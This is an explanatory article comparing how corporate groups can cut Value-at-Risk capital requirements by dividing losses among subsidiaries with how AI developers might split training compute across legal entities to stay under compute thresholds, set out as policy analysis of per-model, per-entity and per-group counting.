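# Can AI Compute Thresholds Be Avoided by Splitting Training Across Subsidiaries? A Comparison with Value-at-Risk Capital Rules

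## What is being compared: capital rules and compute thresholds

Financial regulators require banks and insurers to hold capital (their own money) against possible losses, and have often set the amount using a statistic called Value-at-Risk (VaR). Laws on advanced AI place duties on developers whose models were trained with more than a stated amount of computation. A corporate group can defeat a VaR-based capital rule by dividing its risk among subsidiaries. The question is whether a group could avoid a compute threshold by dividing training in the same way.

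The finance half of the comparison comes from Alfred Galichon's five-page note *The VaR at Risk* (2021). Galichon, an economist then at the École polytechnique, wrote the first version in 2008, revised it in 2010 and posted it online in 2021. He proves that a holding company free to create as many subsidiaries as it needs can divide its risk among them so that their capital requirements add up to zero, while the group bears the same losses as before. Economists call this regulatory arbitrage, which means that a firm changes its form to lower what a rule requires of it without changing the underlying risk.

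### Legal entities and corporate groups

A legal entity is a person or company that the law treats as separate, with its own duties and debts. A company can own property, sign contracts, sue and go bankrupt in its own name, and it can own other companies. A company that owns and controls others is called a holding company, or parent, and the companies it controls are its subsidiaries. Two persons or companies are affiliates if one controls the other or a third controls both, so subsidiaries of the same parent are affiliates of each other and of the parent. A business that the public knows by one name may consist of dozens of legal entities.

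The owners of a company normally have limited liability, which means they can lose what they paid for their shares but do not have to cover the company's debts from their other property. The same protection applies when the owner is itself a company. If a subsidiary borrows $50 million and fails with assets worth $10 million, the lenders lose $40 million and the parent loses only its stake. The usual justification is that few people would invest in a business run by others if they could lose their homes and savings to its debts.

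Courts depart from this rule reluctantly. In the United States, a parent generally "is not liable for the acts of its subsidiaries", according to *United States* (2021), a guide for international companies by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. To hold the parent liable, a claimant must show that the subsidiary acted as its agent or was its "alter ego", a company with no real existence apart from its owner. The Supreme Court called the principle "deeply ingrained" in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about who pays to clean up pollution. Under that ruling, according to Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*, a parent is liable for its subsidiary's pollution only if a court can "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding the separation between the two companies, or if the parent operated the polluting facility itself rather than just running the subsidiary.

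These cases concern debts and damages, not regulatory calculations, but the same legal separateness is why a company might consider splitting its training across subsidiaries. A statute that places a duty on any person who does a certain thing ordinarily applies to the company that did it and not to its parent or sister companies, unless the legislature provides otherwise, as legislatures often do.

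### Capital requirements and Value-at-Risk

A bank lends out money that mostly belongs to other people. When its loans go bad, the losses first reduce the bank's capital, which is the owners' stake, and reach depositors and other creditors only once that capital is gone. An insurer's capital protects its policyholders in a similar way. Because limited liability means the owners can't lose more than their stake, they have some reason to keep it small. A capital requirement sets the minimum capital that a bank or insurer must hold against possible losses.

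To set the floor, a regulator needs some measure of how much the firm might lose. VaR is the loss that the firm will exceed only with a small stated probability, the tail probability, such as 5% or 1%. A tail probability of 5% gives VaR at the 95% level, which Galichon describes as the smallest amount of capital that covers the losses in 95% of cases. For an uncertain loss *X* and a level *α*, here 0.95, his formal definition is

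VaR*α*(*X*) = inf { *x* : Pr(*X* ≤ *x*) > *α* }.

In words, VaR is the point at which the probability of losing *x* or less passes *α*.

Suppose a firm's loss over the coming year is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100 million. There is a 95% chance that the loss will be at most $95 million, so the 95% VaR is $95 million. A regulator who sets capital by this measure will make the firm hold $95 million, which is enough to absorb its loss in nineteen years out of twenty. In the other one, the firm loses between $95 million and $100 million, so it is short by at most $5 million.

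If the first 95% of cases stay the same but the remaining 5% become much worse, so that the loss in a bad year can reach 2 billion, the VaR and the required capital are still 95 million, but the shortfall could be about 1.9 billion. VaR depends on how likely the firm is to pass the mark, not on how far past it the firm may go. Galichon calls this a major flaw and offers his result about subsidiaries as another illustration of it. The flaw mattered in practice because VaR was, in his judgement, the most widely used measure of financial risk when he wrote. He attributed this to its adoption in Basel II, the international agreement on bank capital of that period.

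The result also depends on where the rule applies. In Galichon's setting, each part of the firm holds capital according to its own VaR, and the firm's total requirement is the sum of these amounts. Nobody computes the VaR of the group's combined loss, though that VaR would still be positive.

### Training compute and compute thresholds

The AI models at issue here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little as it processes data. This adjustment is called training, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to do it. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation.

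A compute threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training, which is easy to confuse with the number a chip can perform per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken the total to the distance a car has travelled; on that analogy, operations per second are the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, ten thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, and longer in practice, because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

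A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Lawmakers care about the harm a model might do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. They use compute as a proxy, based on a chain of correlations that Heim and Koessler set out. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors on their training task, a pattern described by "scaling laws". Smaller errors tend to go with greater capabilities. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. More people are also likely to depend on it, which makes a failure more harmful. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm.

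The practical advantages of using compute are easier to defend. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and a company that rents out the chips can help verify it without learning the developer's technical secrets. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that one number captures both the size of a model and the quantity of data behind it. The Commission uses a lower threshold to decide which models count as general-purpose. In explaining that threshold, it concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable approach at present.

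Heim and Koessler also argue that the measure is hard to circumvent, because a developer who reduces training compute will generally end up with a less capable, and therefore less risky, model. This is a good answer to a developer who uses less compute, but it does not settle the case of one who uses the full amount and changes only which company's books it appears on.

Other doubts about the proxy are unrelated to corporate form. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Some models also perform much better when they compute for longer while answering a question, which a count of training operations misses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example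 of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that could outperform many leading 2024 models in mathematics and coding and almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A single company can stay under a threshold in any of these ways without creating a subsidiary. This is one reason Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, want a threshold to serve as a first filter that selects models for closer examination, with later tests used to assess whether they are dangerous.

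Two compute thresholds recur in the law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The other threshold, 10^26 FLOP, comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Maldonado recounts in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that California adopted it in a 2025 statute, and that New York and Illinois have since enacted the same definition. No model on the market had used that much training compute when Biden's order introduced the threshold. Maldonado names Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to reach it.

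The capital required under a VaR rule also rises and falls with the measured risk, whereas the duties tied to a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP take effect only once that figure is passed. To escape a VaR charge altogether, a group would have to bring every subsidiary's VaR down to zero, but to escape a compute threshold it would only have to keep each subsidiary's compute below the threshold.

### Counting by model, by entity or by group

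The law can count compute per model, per entity or per group, and this determines which total must be below the threshold. Per-model counting adds up all the compute that went into one model, whoever supplied it. Per-entity counting adds up the compute of one legal entity. Per-group counting adds up the compute of all companies under common control.

If a holding company divides 3×10^26 FLOP of training equally among four subsidiaries, each uses 0.75×10^26, which is below a threshold of 10^26. Whether the training crosses the threshold depends on how compute is counted and on whether the four shares go into one model or four.

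| What the subsidiaries train | Per-model counting | Per-entity counting | Per-group counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model together | 3×10^26, above | 0.75×10^26 each, below | 3×10^26, above |
| Four separate models | 0.75×10^26 each, below | 0.75×10^26 each, below | 3×10^26, above |

The group can train the one large model and stay below the threshold only if compute is counted per entity. The four separate models also stay below a per-model threshold, but they would do so even if a single company had trained all four, so the corporate split makes no difference in that case. If compute is counted per group, both arrangements exceed the threshold, even though none of the four separate models is especially large. At the European threshold of 10^25, this split fails under every counting method because each subsidiary's share is seven and a half times the limit.

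The main compute thresholds in force, those of the EU and California, apply to individual models. California combines only revenue across a corporate group. *California SB 53* (2025) places the heaviest duties on developers of models above the compute threshold that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A trigger based on an entity's own total is mainly a proposal. Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for one in July 2025. Their sample wording counts dollars instead of operations and would cover any individual or entity that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. New York's law at first included a $100 million minimum for compute costs, but amendments removed it in March 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would keep the 10^26 threshold for each model and reserve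 certain duties for developers that, with their affiliates, have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The bill was introduced in July 2026 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

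## How dividing a firm can take its Value-at-Risk capital to zero

Galichon poses the problem as one for the management of a trading floor. Each desk on the floor bears an uncertain loss and must hold capital equal to its own VaR. The desks' losses *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on always add up to the floor's total loss *X*, which lies somewhere between zero and a maximum *M*. Management chooses how many desks there are and how they divide the total. It therefore looks for the division that will

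minimise VaR*α*(*X*₁) + VaR*α*(*X*₂) + …  subject to  *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … = *X*,

where no desk's VaR may fall below zero. The mathematics is the same if the desks are subsidiaries of a holding company.

### Cutting the loss into bands

The construction starts by cutting the range from zero to *M* into bands, narrow enough that the total loss has less than a 5% chance of landing in any one of them. This is always possible when no single amount of loss has a positive probability of its own. Management then assigns each band to one subsidiary. If the total loss lands in a subsidiary's band, that subsidiary bears all of it, and otherwise it bears nothing. In symbols, with *x*ᵢ₋₁ and *x*ᵢ as the edges of band *i*,

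*X*ᵢ = *X* if *X* lies between *x*ᵢ₋₁ and *x*ᵢ, and *X*ᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The total loss can fall in only one band, so only one subsidiary pays, and it pays all of *X*. The subsidiaries' losses therefore always add up to the original loss. But each subsidiary has a more than 95% chance of losing nothing, so zero capital covers its losses in 95% of cases. This makes each subsidiary's VaR zero, and the sum of their VaRs is also zero.

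As a single company, the firm with an evenly spread loss of up to $100 million must hold $95 million in capital. Suppose it creates 21 subsidiaries and divides the range of losses into 21 equal bands, each about $4.76 million wide. Each subsidiary owes the full loss if it lands in that subsidiary's band, and the chance of this is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. A loss of $60 million falls in the thirteenth band, which runs from about $57.1 million to $61.9 million, so the thirteenth subsidiary owes $60 million and the other twenty owe nothing. But at the start of the year, each subsidiary could show its regulator with more than the required 95% confidence that it would lose nothing, so none had to hold any capital.

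The group's total loss is the same as before, but its creditors are much worse off. Before the split, the loss that capital did not cover averaged $125,000 a year. After the split, no capital covers the loss, so the average uncovered loss is $50 million a year, 400 times as much, unless the parent chooses to pay. One subsidiary fails every year, even though each fails only about once in 21 years, which meets the regulator's standard.

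The saving depends on how the subsidiaries divide the loss, not just on how many there are. If each of the 21 took an equal percentage share, each would have a VaR of about $4.5 million and the total would still be $95 million. Dividing the loss into layers, as insurers often do, with one subsidiary paying the first $4.76 million, another the next $4.76 million, and so on, would not help either. In both arrangements the subsidiaries' losses rise and fall together (they are "comonotonic"), so their VaRs add up exactly to the VaR of the whole. Galichon describes this as the regulator's best case. The bands avoid it because in a year when one subsidiary has a loss, the others pay nothing.

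Twenty equal bands would not be enough under Galichon's definition, which makes VaR zero only if the chance of losing nothing exceeds 95%. With twenty bands, that chance would be exactly 95%. Each subsidiary's VaR would then be the bottom of its band, and the twenty requirements would total $950 million, ten times what the undivided firm must hold. Many authors define VaR so that exactly 95% is enough, and under that definition twenty bands would suffice.

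### Drawing a subsidiary at random

Bands do not work when a single loss amount has a large probability. Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of losing exactly $50 million and otherwise loses nothing. However finely management divides the range of losses, one subsidiary's band will contain $50 million. That subsidiary will have a 20% chance of losing $50 million, so it will need $50 million of capital, just as the undivided firm does.

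Galichon's answer is a lottery in which the parent draws one of its *N* subsidiaries at random, with equal probability, whenever a loss occurs. That subsidiary covers the whole loss, so the parent keeps no risk. With five subsidiaries, each has a 4% chance of having to pay the $50 million, so each has a VaR of zero. More generally, a subsidiary's chance of having to pay is never more than 1/*N*, so 21 subsidiaries are enough at the 95% level, whatever the distribution of the loss. Galichon's remark on the lottery gives the condition as *N* ≥ 1/*α*, which is right only if *α* there means the 5% tail probability and not, as elsewhere in the note, the 95% level.

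### What a few subsidiaries can achieve

A group may not be able to create 21 subsidiaries, and Galichon left open how far a smaller number could reduce the requirement. Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017) showed in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing* that if *N* subsidiaries each face a VaR rule with tail probability *a*, the lowest possible total requirement is the VaR of the whole loss at tail probability *N* × *a*. Two subsidiaries under a 5% rule can therefore operate with the capital that a single company would need under a 10% rule. Tail probabilities also add when they differ, so if one subsidiary is in a country with a 5% rule and another is in a country with a 1% rule, the lowest total is the VaR of the whole loss at 6%.

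No division can do better. Each subsidiary's loss exceeds its own VaR with probability at most *a*, so the probability that at least one subsidiary's loss exceeds its VaR is at most *N* × *a*. Otherwise, every subsidiary stays within its VaR, and the total loss is at most the sum of the VaRs. The total loss therefore exceeds that sum with probability at most *N* × *a*, so the sum cannot be smaller than the VaR of the whole firm at tail probability *N* × *a*.

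To reach this minimum, the group has one subsidiary take the whole loss in the worst 5% of cases, another take it in the next worst 5%, and so on, with the last subsidiary taking the loss in all remaining cases. Every subsidiary except the last has a VaR of zero. In the running example, the total capital for *N* subsidiaries is 100 − 5*N* million dollars. With two subsidiaries, one bears the whole loss when it exceeds $95 million and needs no capital, while the other bears any loss up to $95 million and needs $90 million. With ten subsidiaries, the total is $50 million.

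*Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet* (Weber, 2017) extended the result to every risk measure that, like VaR, ignores what happens beyond some fixed tail probability. Once the subsidiaries' tail probabilities add up to one, their total requirement falls to what the group would need if its best possible outcome were certain. Weber's main concern is Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers, which requires enough capital that ruin occurs "no more often than once in every 200 cases". This is VaR at the 99.5% level, with a tail probability of 0.5%, so the full effect takes about 200 subsidiaries.

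That number applies to a firm that expects some loss in nearly every year. Embrechts and colleagues point out that the requirement falls to zero once the probability of any loss at all is below *N* × *a*. Suppose an insurer covers only one kind of disaster, which has a 0.8% chance of happening in a year and would cost the insurer $1 billion. As a single company, it must hold the full $1 billion. If two subsidiaries drew lots for the claim, each would have a 0.4% chance of paying, and neither would have to hold any capital. A group therefore needs fewer subsidiaries when its losses are rare and large, which is when capital matters most.

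A group that divides its losses this way depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose the group with two subsidiaries has slightly misjudged the odds, and the chance of a loss above $95 million is really 5.1%. The subsidiary that takes those losses then has a VaR of just over $95 million instead of zero. Together the two need about $185 million, nearly twice as much as the undivided firm. Embrechts and colleagues prove that if the tail probabilities add up to less than one and VaR governs even one of the units, no division that minimizes total capital is robust to small errors in the model. A group with more subsidiaries than it needs can protect itself by keeping the probability of each band well below 5%.

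The same division can also arise without a holding company. Embrechts and colleagues study a market in which independent firms trade risks, each trying to keep its own capital requirement low. If all of them use VaR and the chance of a loss is no greater than the sum of their tail probabilities, this division is an equilibrium, and the price of passing on a loss is zero because taking a slice of it does not add to the capital a firm must hold.

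### Subadditivity

A risk measure is subadditive if the whole never needs more capital than the sum of its parts. Writing *ρ* for the measure, this means that for any two losses

*ρ*(*X* + *Y*) ≤ *ρ*(*X*) + *ρ*(*Y*).

VaR lacks this property. In the case of two subsidiaries, the whole firm needs $95 million of capital, but the parts need $0 and $90 million, a total of $90 million. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, made subadditivity one of four properties that a sound, or "coherent", measure should have. The others are that a position that loses more in every case never needs less capital, that adding a guaranteed loss of $1 raises the requirement by $1, and that doubling a position doubles its requirement. They also noted that a firm would have a motive to split into separate companies if its capital requirement were not subadditive.

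Economists usually defend subadditivity by appealing to diversification, in which one business's gains can offset another's losses. Galichon offers his result as a different argument for subadditivity, one that does not depend on whether diversification is good. Without subadditivity, the amount of capital depends on where management draws the boundaries between companies. He contrasts this with the Modigliani–Miller theorem in corporate finance, under which a firm cannot, under ideal conditions, change its value by rearranging the claims on its assets. A VaR requirement acts as a tax on risk that is not proportional to the amount of risk, so the arrangement matters.

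Wang (2016), in the lecture course *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, classifies risk measures by how much a firm can gain from dividing a loss. The gain from regulatory arbitrage is the requirement for the undivided loss minus the lowest total requirement that can be reached by dividing it into any number of parts. A measure is free of arbitrage if this gain is zero for every loss. This is true exactly when the measure is subadditive, meaning that the requirement for a combined loss never exceeds the total for its parts. If a measure is not subadditive, there are two losses that a firm can separate to lower its total requirement. Wang distinguishes three further classes, in which the gain is always finite, infinite for some losses, or infinite for every loss. VaR belongs to the last class.

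Wang's gain is infinite, while Galichon only brings the requirement down to zero, because Wang allows negative requirements. Suppose that each year, whichever of the 21 subsidiaries has the loss land in its band bears that loss and also pays $1 million to each of the other twenty. These side payments cancel out across the group, but each subsidiary now has a better than 95% chance of gaining $1 million, so its VaR is minus $1 million. Larger side payments would lower it without limit. Galichon excludes this by not letting any VaR fall below zero. Weber regards such schemes as less relevant in practice, since they require subsidiaries to risk arbitrarily large losses.

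### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall at the 5% level, sometimes called Tail-Value-at-Risk, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For the firm in the example, those losses range from $95 million to $100 million, so its expected shortfall is $97.5 million. For a single company, this capital requirement is only slightly higher than the VaR of $95 million.

VaR and expected shortfall diverge once the firm divides itself. With two subsidiaries, the one that bears any loss above $95 million in full has a VaR of zero, but it loses $97.5 million on average in its worst 5% of cases. Under expected shortfall, it therefore needs as much capital as the undivided firm, and the other subsidiary needs a further $92.5 million. For various numbers of subsidiaries, the table below shows the capital required under expected shortfall for the division that minimizes capital under VaR. It assumes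 that a loss probability of exactly 5% is acceptable, so twenty subsidiaries are enough to bring VaR capital to zero.

| Number of subsidiaries | Total VaR capital ($ million) | Average loss that this capital does not cover ($ million) | Total expected-shortfall capital ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0.125 | 97.5 |
| 2 | 90 | 5 | 190 |
| 5 | 75 | 18.1 | 437.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 35 | 750 |
| 20 | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |

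Expected shortfall always behaves this way because it is subadditive. In the group's worst 5% of cases, a subsidiary's average loss cannot be greater than its average loss in its own worst 5%. Adding these losses across the subsidiaries shows that the group's expected shortfall cannot exceed the sum of theirs. A group under such a rule cannot lower its requirement by splitting, and if it splits in the way that reduces VaR capital, its requirement rises tenfold.

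Subadditivity removes the gain from splitting, but it does not prevent every way of gaming a rule. In *A Dual Characterisation of Regulatory Arbitrage for Coherent Risk Measures*, Herdegen and Khan (2020) use the term regulatory arbitrage for a situation in which no efficient portfolio exists for an investor who weighs return against measured risk. They prove that only a risk measure as conservative as the worst-case measure can rule this out.

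Bank regulators have partly replaced VaR with expected shortfall. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, adopted expected shortfall in 2016 for the internal models that banks use to measure market risk, the risk of losses on assets they trade. Embrechts and colleagues quote the committee's aim of capturing "tail risk" more prudently during market stress. They add that credit risk, the risk that borrowers will not repay, stayed under a VaR rule. For insurers, Switzerland uses expected shortfall and the EU uses VaR.

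Even for market risk, the change was still incomplete in early December 2026. US regulators had issued new capital proposals in March, withdrawing a controversial version from 2023 (R Street Institute, 2026, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The proposal set no deadline for banks to comply, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*) expected this to hamper preparations. The proposal also softened the new approach to internal models, cutting its impact on capital by 59%, according to the derivatives industry's trade body (Bautzer, 2026, *US regulators cut FRTB's IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*). The European Commission was planning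 permanent changes to its own version of the market-risk rules, to keep European banks on equal terms with American ones (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*).

If only some units move to expected shortfall, a group that can choose where to place its losses can still reduce its capital. The theorem of Embrechts and colleagues covers groups in which some units face VaR and others face expected shortfall. Suppose one of the two subsidiaries in the example is under expected shortfall and the other is under VaR, both at 5%. The group can assign the losses in the worst 5% of outcomes to the VaR subsidiary, which needs no capital for them. The expected shortfall subsidiary then needs $92.5 million, less than the $97.5 million the whole group would need under expected shortfall. The saving is certain to disappear only when every unit is under a rule that counts tail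 losses.

### The defence of Value-at-Risk

VaR has serious defenders. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?*, start from a regulator who wants creditors to be safe but also recognises that capital is expensive. If a firm with loss *X* holds capital *d*, the part of the loss that its capital does not cover is *X* − *d* when this is positive and zero otherwise. The regulator chooses *d* to minimise

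(average uncovered loss) + *ε* × *d*,

where *ε* is the cost of each dollar of capital. An extra dollar always costs *ε*, and it saves creditors a dollar only in the cases where the loss exceeds the capital. It is worth requiring until the probability of those cases has fallen to *ε*. The best requirement is therefore VaR with tail probability *ε*. In the running example, a capital cost of 5% leads to the familiar $95 million. Dhaene and colleagues stress that VaR does not measure the risk here. The uncovered loss does that, and VaR is simply the amount of capital that balances it against cost.

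Their objection to subadditive rules concerns mergers. If two firms merge and keep all their capital, their creditors as a whole can only benefit, because one firm's surplus can pay for the other's losses. But a subadditive rule may let the merged firm hold less capital than the two held separately, and the reduction can be too large. Their example of two portfolios can be scaled up to two insurers that each face a loss between $0 and $100 million. Losses above $90 million hit both insurers at once and in equal amounts, and below that level the two losses are independent. Under expected shortfall for the worst 15% of cases, each insurer must hold $92.5 million, and their average uncovered losses total about $560,000. After a merger, the requirement falls from $185 million to $180 million, and the average uncovered loss rises to $1 million.

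Keeping companies separate also limits how far losses spread. If one company fails, the other's creditors still have claims on a solvent firm, whereas after a merger, losses in either business put both sets of creditors at risk. Dhaene and colleagues note that mergers typically make a breakdown of the whole financial system more likely for this reason. On this view, a rule that rewards firms for merging may make the financial system less safe.

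This is a good argument against allowing too large a discount for mergers, but it does not defend VaR against Galichon's criticism. VaR is subadditive for some pairs of losses, and Dhaene and colleagues acknowledge that it can then increase the uncovered loss after a merger in the same way. They also prove that a subadditive requirement passes their test, which adds uncovered losses to the cost of capital, if it is at least as large as the VaR with tail probability *ε*. Expected shortfall at the same level meets that condition. The split into 21 subsidiaries fails their test. With a capital cost of 5%, the undivided firm has a combined cost of about $4.9 million, nearly all of it from holding $95 million in capital. The 21 subsidiaries hold no capital, but their uncovered losses cost $50 million. VaR may be a sensible way to set capital for a given firm, but it is a poor one when the firm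 can choose how many subsidiaries to split into.

VaR does have the practical advantage of being easy for supervisors to check. At the 95% level, losses should exceed the reported figure about one time in twenty, and a supervisor only has to count how often they do. As Wang explains, expected shortfall has no equally simple test, although researchers disagree about how much this matters.

### What the result assumes

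Galichon calls the example far too stylised to model what happened in the credit markets in 2007 and 2008. Its most demanding assumption is that a group can write contracts that divide its losses by outcome. He describes the bands as digital options, which pay out only if some quantity ends up within a stated range, and notes that combinations of ordinary options can approximate them. But an ordinary option depends on a public market price, whereas these contracts depend on the group's own total loss. Weber leaves it to future research to base such contracts on traded securities, or at least on quantities that managers cannot easily manipulate.

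Manipulation is a concern because the bands can reward managers for letting losses grow. In the example with 21 subsidiaries, the twentieth band ends at about $95.2 million. If the group's loss is $95 million near the end of the year, the managers of the twentieth subsidiary can save their company by letting the loss grow by $300,000, which shifts the whole loss to the twenty-first. Embrechts and colleagues show that no division that minimizes capital can avoid this kind of conflict if two or more of the units are under VaR. Dividing the loss into layers or percentage shares avoids the conflict but saves no capital.

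A group that places its existing businesses in separate companies, without contracts to redistribute their losses, may not lower its capital requirement. If the losses follow a bell curve or one of several related distributions, VaR is subadditive at the levels regulators use, as Dhaene and colleagues note, so separate companies need at least as much capital in total as a single one. *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026) shows that when losses have sufficiently heavy tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more common than under a bell curve, the VaR of the whole can exceed the sum of the parts' VaRs at every probability level. An ordinary division between businesses would then be enough to lower the requirement.

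The basic result also assumes that subsidiaries cost nothing to set up and run. In the running example, each additional subsidiary up to the twentieth lowers the requirement by $5 million. If capital costs the group 8% a year more than borrowing, this saves $400,000 a year, so a subsidiary that costs more than that to license, staff and audit is not worth creating. Galichon suggests that a regulator could add a charge that rises with the number of subsidiaries, but he does not say how large it should be. A subsidiary with no capital might also struggle to sell insurance, since Dhaene and colleagues cite considerable evidence that demand depends on the insurer's solvency.

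The saving depends on each subsidiary having its own capital requirement. A requirement based on the group's consolidated balance sheet would stay at $95 million regardless of the number of subsidiaries. EU insurance rules essentially require this consolidated approach, although Weber doubts that they can cover every network of companies.

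## The case that a compute threshold per legal entity invites the same division

If a law applies a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to each legal entity, a holding company can avoid all the duties by dividing 3×10^26 FLOP of training equally among four subsidiaries. The group still performs the same number of operations for the same owners.

Three subsidiaries would be just enough, because each would use exactly 10^26 FLOP and the threshold applies only above that amount. The fourth puts each company 25% below the threshold. At a threshold of 10^25, the same training would take 30 subsidiaries. In general, a group that uses total compute *C* needs *C*/*T* subsidiaries, rounded up, to keep each one from exceeding a threshold *T*.

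A group could avoid a spending trigger in the same way. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a sample trigger of $1 billion a year. A group that spends $3.2 billion a year could have each of four subsidiaries spend $800 million, and on a literal reading the law would cover none of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this objection and reply that existing law has ways to deal with such manoeuvres. They also write that regulation should in some cases target "closely related groups of entities", but their sample wording does not mention affiliates.

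In theory, this division is easier than the one that defeats a VaR rule, because the group can split the compute equally among its subsidiaries. It needs no contracts that assign each outcome to a particular subsidiary.

### Why an exemption for small entities rewards splitting

The weakness does not come from the choice of 10^26 or from careless drafting. Any rule that applies to each entity separately and exempts small ones has it. Let *b*(*x*) be the burden that a rule places on an entity with training compute *x*. This could be the cost of complying, or simply 1 if the duties apply and 0 if they do not. The exemption means that *b*(*x*) = 0 whenever *x* is at most *T*. Take any amount *C* that does carry a burden, and divide it equally among *n* entities, with *n* large enough that *C*/*n* is at most *T*. Then

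*n* × *b*(*C*/*n*) = 0 < *b*(*C*).

A subadditive rule never imposes more on the whole than on its parts combined, so *b*(*C*) would have to be no greater than *n* × *b*(*C*/*n*). Here *b*(*C*) is greater, so the rule is not subadditive.

The proof makes no assumption about the burden above *T*. Applying the burden only to compute above the threshold, as an income tax with a personal allowance does with income, would therefore not remove the incentive to split. If *T* is 10^26 FLOP, a company with 3×10^26 FLOP would bear the burden on 2×10^26 of it, while three subsidiaries with 10^26 each would bear none.

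A rule applied per entity therefore cannot both exempt small entities and prevent groups from gaining by splitting. However low the threshold, a group could divide into enough subsidiaries to keep each one exempt, so the rule could remove the gain from splitting only by exempting everyone. Lowering the threshold only raises the number of subsidiaries a group needs. That may deter splitting in practice if subsidiaries are expensive, but the proof covers only the burden the rule imposes, not the cost of subsidiaries.

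The simplest alternative that companies can't avoid by splitting is a charge proportional to compute. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer pays $100,000 for every 10^24 FLOP. The example group owes $30 million in total, whether it is one company or four subsidiaries that pay $7.5 million each. But a university that trains a model with 10^24 FLOP owes $100,000, whereas it owed nothing under the threshold.

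No split-proof rule could charge the university less while still collecting $30 million from the large developer. The university uses one three-hundredth of the developer's compute, so if it paid less than one three-hundredth of the developer's charge, the developer could split into 300 companies of the university's size and pay less in total. Subadditivity therefore sets a minimum charge for small developers, and a proportional charge equals that minimum.

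Lawmakers could collect a proportional tax, but the duties attached to compute thresholds are mostly tasks, such as evaluating a model or reporting serious incidents, which seem hard to scale down in proportion. Applying the full duties to every developer would also prevent avoidance by splitting, since each new subsidiary would add another set of duties, but it would be much harder on small developers than a proportional tax.

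The exemption is also one of the main reasons for having a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the threshold to be high enough to spare start-ups and avoid pushing the market towards a few large firms. They also want regulators to spend their limited time and technical expertise on the companies at the frontier. A proportional charge would require an authority to measure the compute of every developer in the country.

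### The same step as in Value-at-Risk

VaR has this weakness because it also has an exemption, for rare losses. Suppose a firm loses $100 million with probability *p* and otherwise loses nothing. Weber describes VaR and related measures with a function *g* that gives the fraction of such an all-or-nothing loss the firm must hold as capital, so this firm must hold $100 million × *g*(*p*). For VaR with a tail probability of 5%, *g*(*p*) is 0 when *p* is at most 5% and 1 when it is higher. The graph of a compute threshold has the same shape, a single step from 0 to 1, but its horizontal axis shows operations instead of probability.

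The firm can also divide its risk the way the example group divides its compute. If the firm has a 15% chance of losing $100 million, it must hold $100 million in capital. If it sets up four subsidiaries and draws one at random to bear any loss, each has a 3.75% chance of losing $100 million and needs no capital. For both probability and compute, the total is three times the limit, and each subsidiary's share is three-quarters of it.

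For expected shortfall at the 5% level, *g* rises steadily from 0 to 1 as *p* goes from zero to 5%, and then stays at 1. Each of the four subsidiaries would need $75 million, so the split would triple the group's requirement from $100 million to $300 million. An equivalent charge for compute would rise in proportion from the first operation and stop rising at *T*. Splitting would not reduce it, but it would again fall on small developers. The zero below 5% was a side effect of the statistic bank regulators had chosen, so they could remove it by choosing another. Lawmakers who set a compute threshold deliberately include the zero below *T* to spare small developers.

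Under a 5% VaR rule, 21 subsidiaries are always enough, however large the loss, because probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. Compute has no such limit, so a group needs more subsidiaries to stay under the threshold as its compute grows. The table compares a firm under a VaR rule with the example group as both grow tenfold and then a hundredfold.

| Largest possible loss | Subsidiaries that bring VaR capital to zero | Training compute (FLOP) | Subsidiaries needed at a threshold of 10^26 | Subsidiaries needed at a threshold of 10^25 |
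|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 21 | 3×10^26 | 3 | 30 |
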